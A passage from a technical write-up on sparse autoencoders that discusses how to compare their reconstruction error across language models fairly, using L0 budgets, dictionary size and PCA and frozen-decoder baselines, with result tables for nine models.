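| Active latents | 64 | 64 | 12.5% of the width against 1.6% |
| Active latents as a share of width | 64 | 512 | Eight times as many latents to read per token |
| Total latents | 16,384 | 16,384 | 32 times the width against 4 times |
| Total latents as a multiple of width | 2,048 | 16,384 | Eight times as many latents to choose from |

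Matching L0 gives a reader of the dictionary the same amount to read per token, and the same sentence may involve about the same number of concepts in either model. But reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the model's width, and 64 latents are much closer to that point in a small model, which is a reason to match L0 relative to width instead. Ideally, the budget would be proportional to the number of features at each site, but that number is what the comparison is meant to find.

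The total number of latents raises the same problem. He and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents are 7.1 times as wide as the activations of Gemma 2 2B and 4.6 times as wide as those of the 9B model. Using the same ratio of latents to activation width for both models gives the wider model an advantage, since a larger dictionary carries more information in the choice of latents. Specifying which 64 of 3,072 latents are active takes about 445 bits, compared with about 600 bits for 64 of 16,384. Gao and colleagues similarly call error comparisons across dictionary sizes unfair.

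L0 usually affects error more than the number of latents does. Delisle and Tan retrained their GPT-2 SAEs with different budgets. The standard SAE had a content FVU of 0.149, which fell to 0.131 with twice as many latents and to 0.113 with twice as many active latents. Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 gives a similar result. Starting from 131,072 latents with 32 active, doubling the active latents lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.37, and reaching 0.37 by adding latents instead takes four times as many.

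To make a difference between sites easier to interpret, a researcher can train several SAEs at each site, plot error against L0, and report how many more active latents one site needs to match the other's error. A gap that doubling L0 would close is easier to interpret than a gap of 0.05 in FVU. If the curves cross, neither site is harder in general, and the result of a comparison at a single L0 would depend on which L0 was chosen.

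Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on earlier layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens to converge, so it is safer to train each SAE until its error stops falling than to train them all on the same number of tokens. The error also depends on the text, including its length. Tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the stream there contains more features. When He and colleagues ran their layer 15 SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, the error on the last 1,024 tokens was 12% above the training error, even though L0 had risen from 50 to 55.

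Even with an equal budget, the encoder may choose poor latents or strengths for a token, which would be a fault of the SAE and not of the layer. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) tested this by optimising the latent activations directly for each input. This increased the variance explained but only slightly reduced the nonlinear error, the part that a linear function of the activation can't predict. Better encoding would therefore close some gaps between sites, but probably not all of them.

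### Principal components as a reference point

A reference method that adapts to each site can show how much of a difference the SAE itself is responsible for. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the top k of a site's principal axes, or components. Its error is the share of variance along the others, and no other fixed set of k directions gives a lower one. The researcher sets k equal to the SAE's L0, so that both methods use the same number of coefficients per token, and computes

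gain = 1 − (SAE error ÷ PCA error)

Suppose SAEs at two sites both have an FVU of 0.15 with 64 active latents. At the first site, the top 64 principal components hold 80% of the variance, so the PCA error is 0.20 and the SAE's error is 25% lower. At the second, they hold only 45%, so the PCA error is 0.55 and the SAE's error is 73% lower. The variance at the second site is spread over many more directions, so the SAE there had to find a much larger amount of sparse structure to reach the same FVU.

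Delisle and Tan report results for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which both have 12 layers and a width of 768. Both SAEs had 3,072 latents, with 64 active, and were trained on the same text. Their content FVUs were nearly equal, at 0.141 for GPT-2 and 0.151 for Pythia-160M. The PCA errors were 0.545 and 0.439, so the SAE's error was 74% lower than PCA's in GPT-2 and 66% lower in Pythia-160M. Judged by FVU alone, the two sites look about equally hard, but the PCA errors suggest that GPT-2's is harder and that its SAE did better.

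The next table gives content FVU for all nine models, with PCA using the 64 components after the dominant one. Delisle and Tan also tested an adaptive version, which picks the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token. The ratios in the table are the SAE's error divided by PCA's, so a lower ratio is better for the SAE. The scores come from one training run and use activations from the training set, so they differ slightly from those in the previous section.

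| Model | Width | SAE error | PCA error | SAE ÷ PCA | SAE ÷ adaptive PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.141 | 0.545 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.116 | 0.336 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.151 | 0.439 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.229 | 0.660 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.282 | 0.745 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.247 | 0.693 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
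| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.207 | 0.523 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.316 | 0.595 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the SAE's error rises 2.4-fold and PCA's rises 2.2-fold, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Most of the rise therefore appears with any method that has to describe a wider activation with 64 numbers, and isn't a failure of SAE training. The comparison with PCA doesn't show whether the cause is richer activations or a smaller budget relative to width, because PCA's 64 components are also a smaller share of the larger model's width.

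The choice of baseline also matters. Compared with adaptive PCA, the SAEs do better as the Pythia models get larger, with the ratio of SAE error to adaptive PCA error falling from 0.55 to 0.44. Adaptive PCA is closer to an SAE than ordinary PCA is because it also selects directions for each token, but it has only as many to select from as the activation has coordinates. Ordinary PCA uses the same directions for every token, so its error doesn't account for the size of the dictionary.

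Qwen is the only clear case in the table where the remaining difference comes from the dictionary. Its ratio is far above the others, and even on ordinary tokens about 27 of the dictionary's 64 active latents partly overlap with the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training lowers the ratio to 0.36, the same as Llama's.

A frozen dictionary is a useful second reference because it can have the same number of latents as the trained one. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it on two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, that represent each pixel of the Earth's surface as a vector. With 16 active latents, the trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained on AlphaEarth and 8.4% on Tessera, while SAEs with frozen decoders left 22% and 47%. On Tessera, the frozen version did about as well as PCA, so nearly all of the trained SAE's advantage over PCA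 came from learning its directions rather than from having many to choose from.
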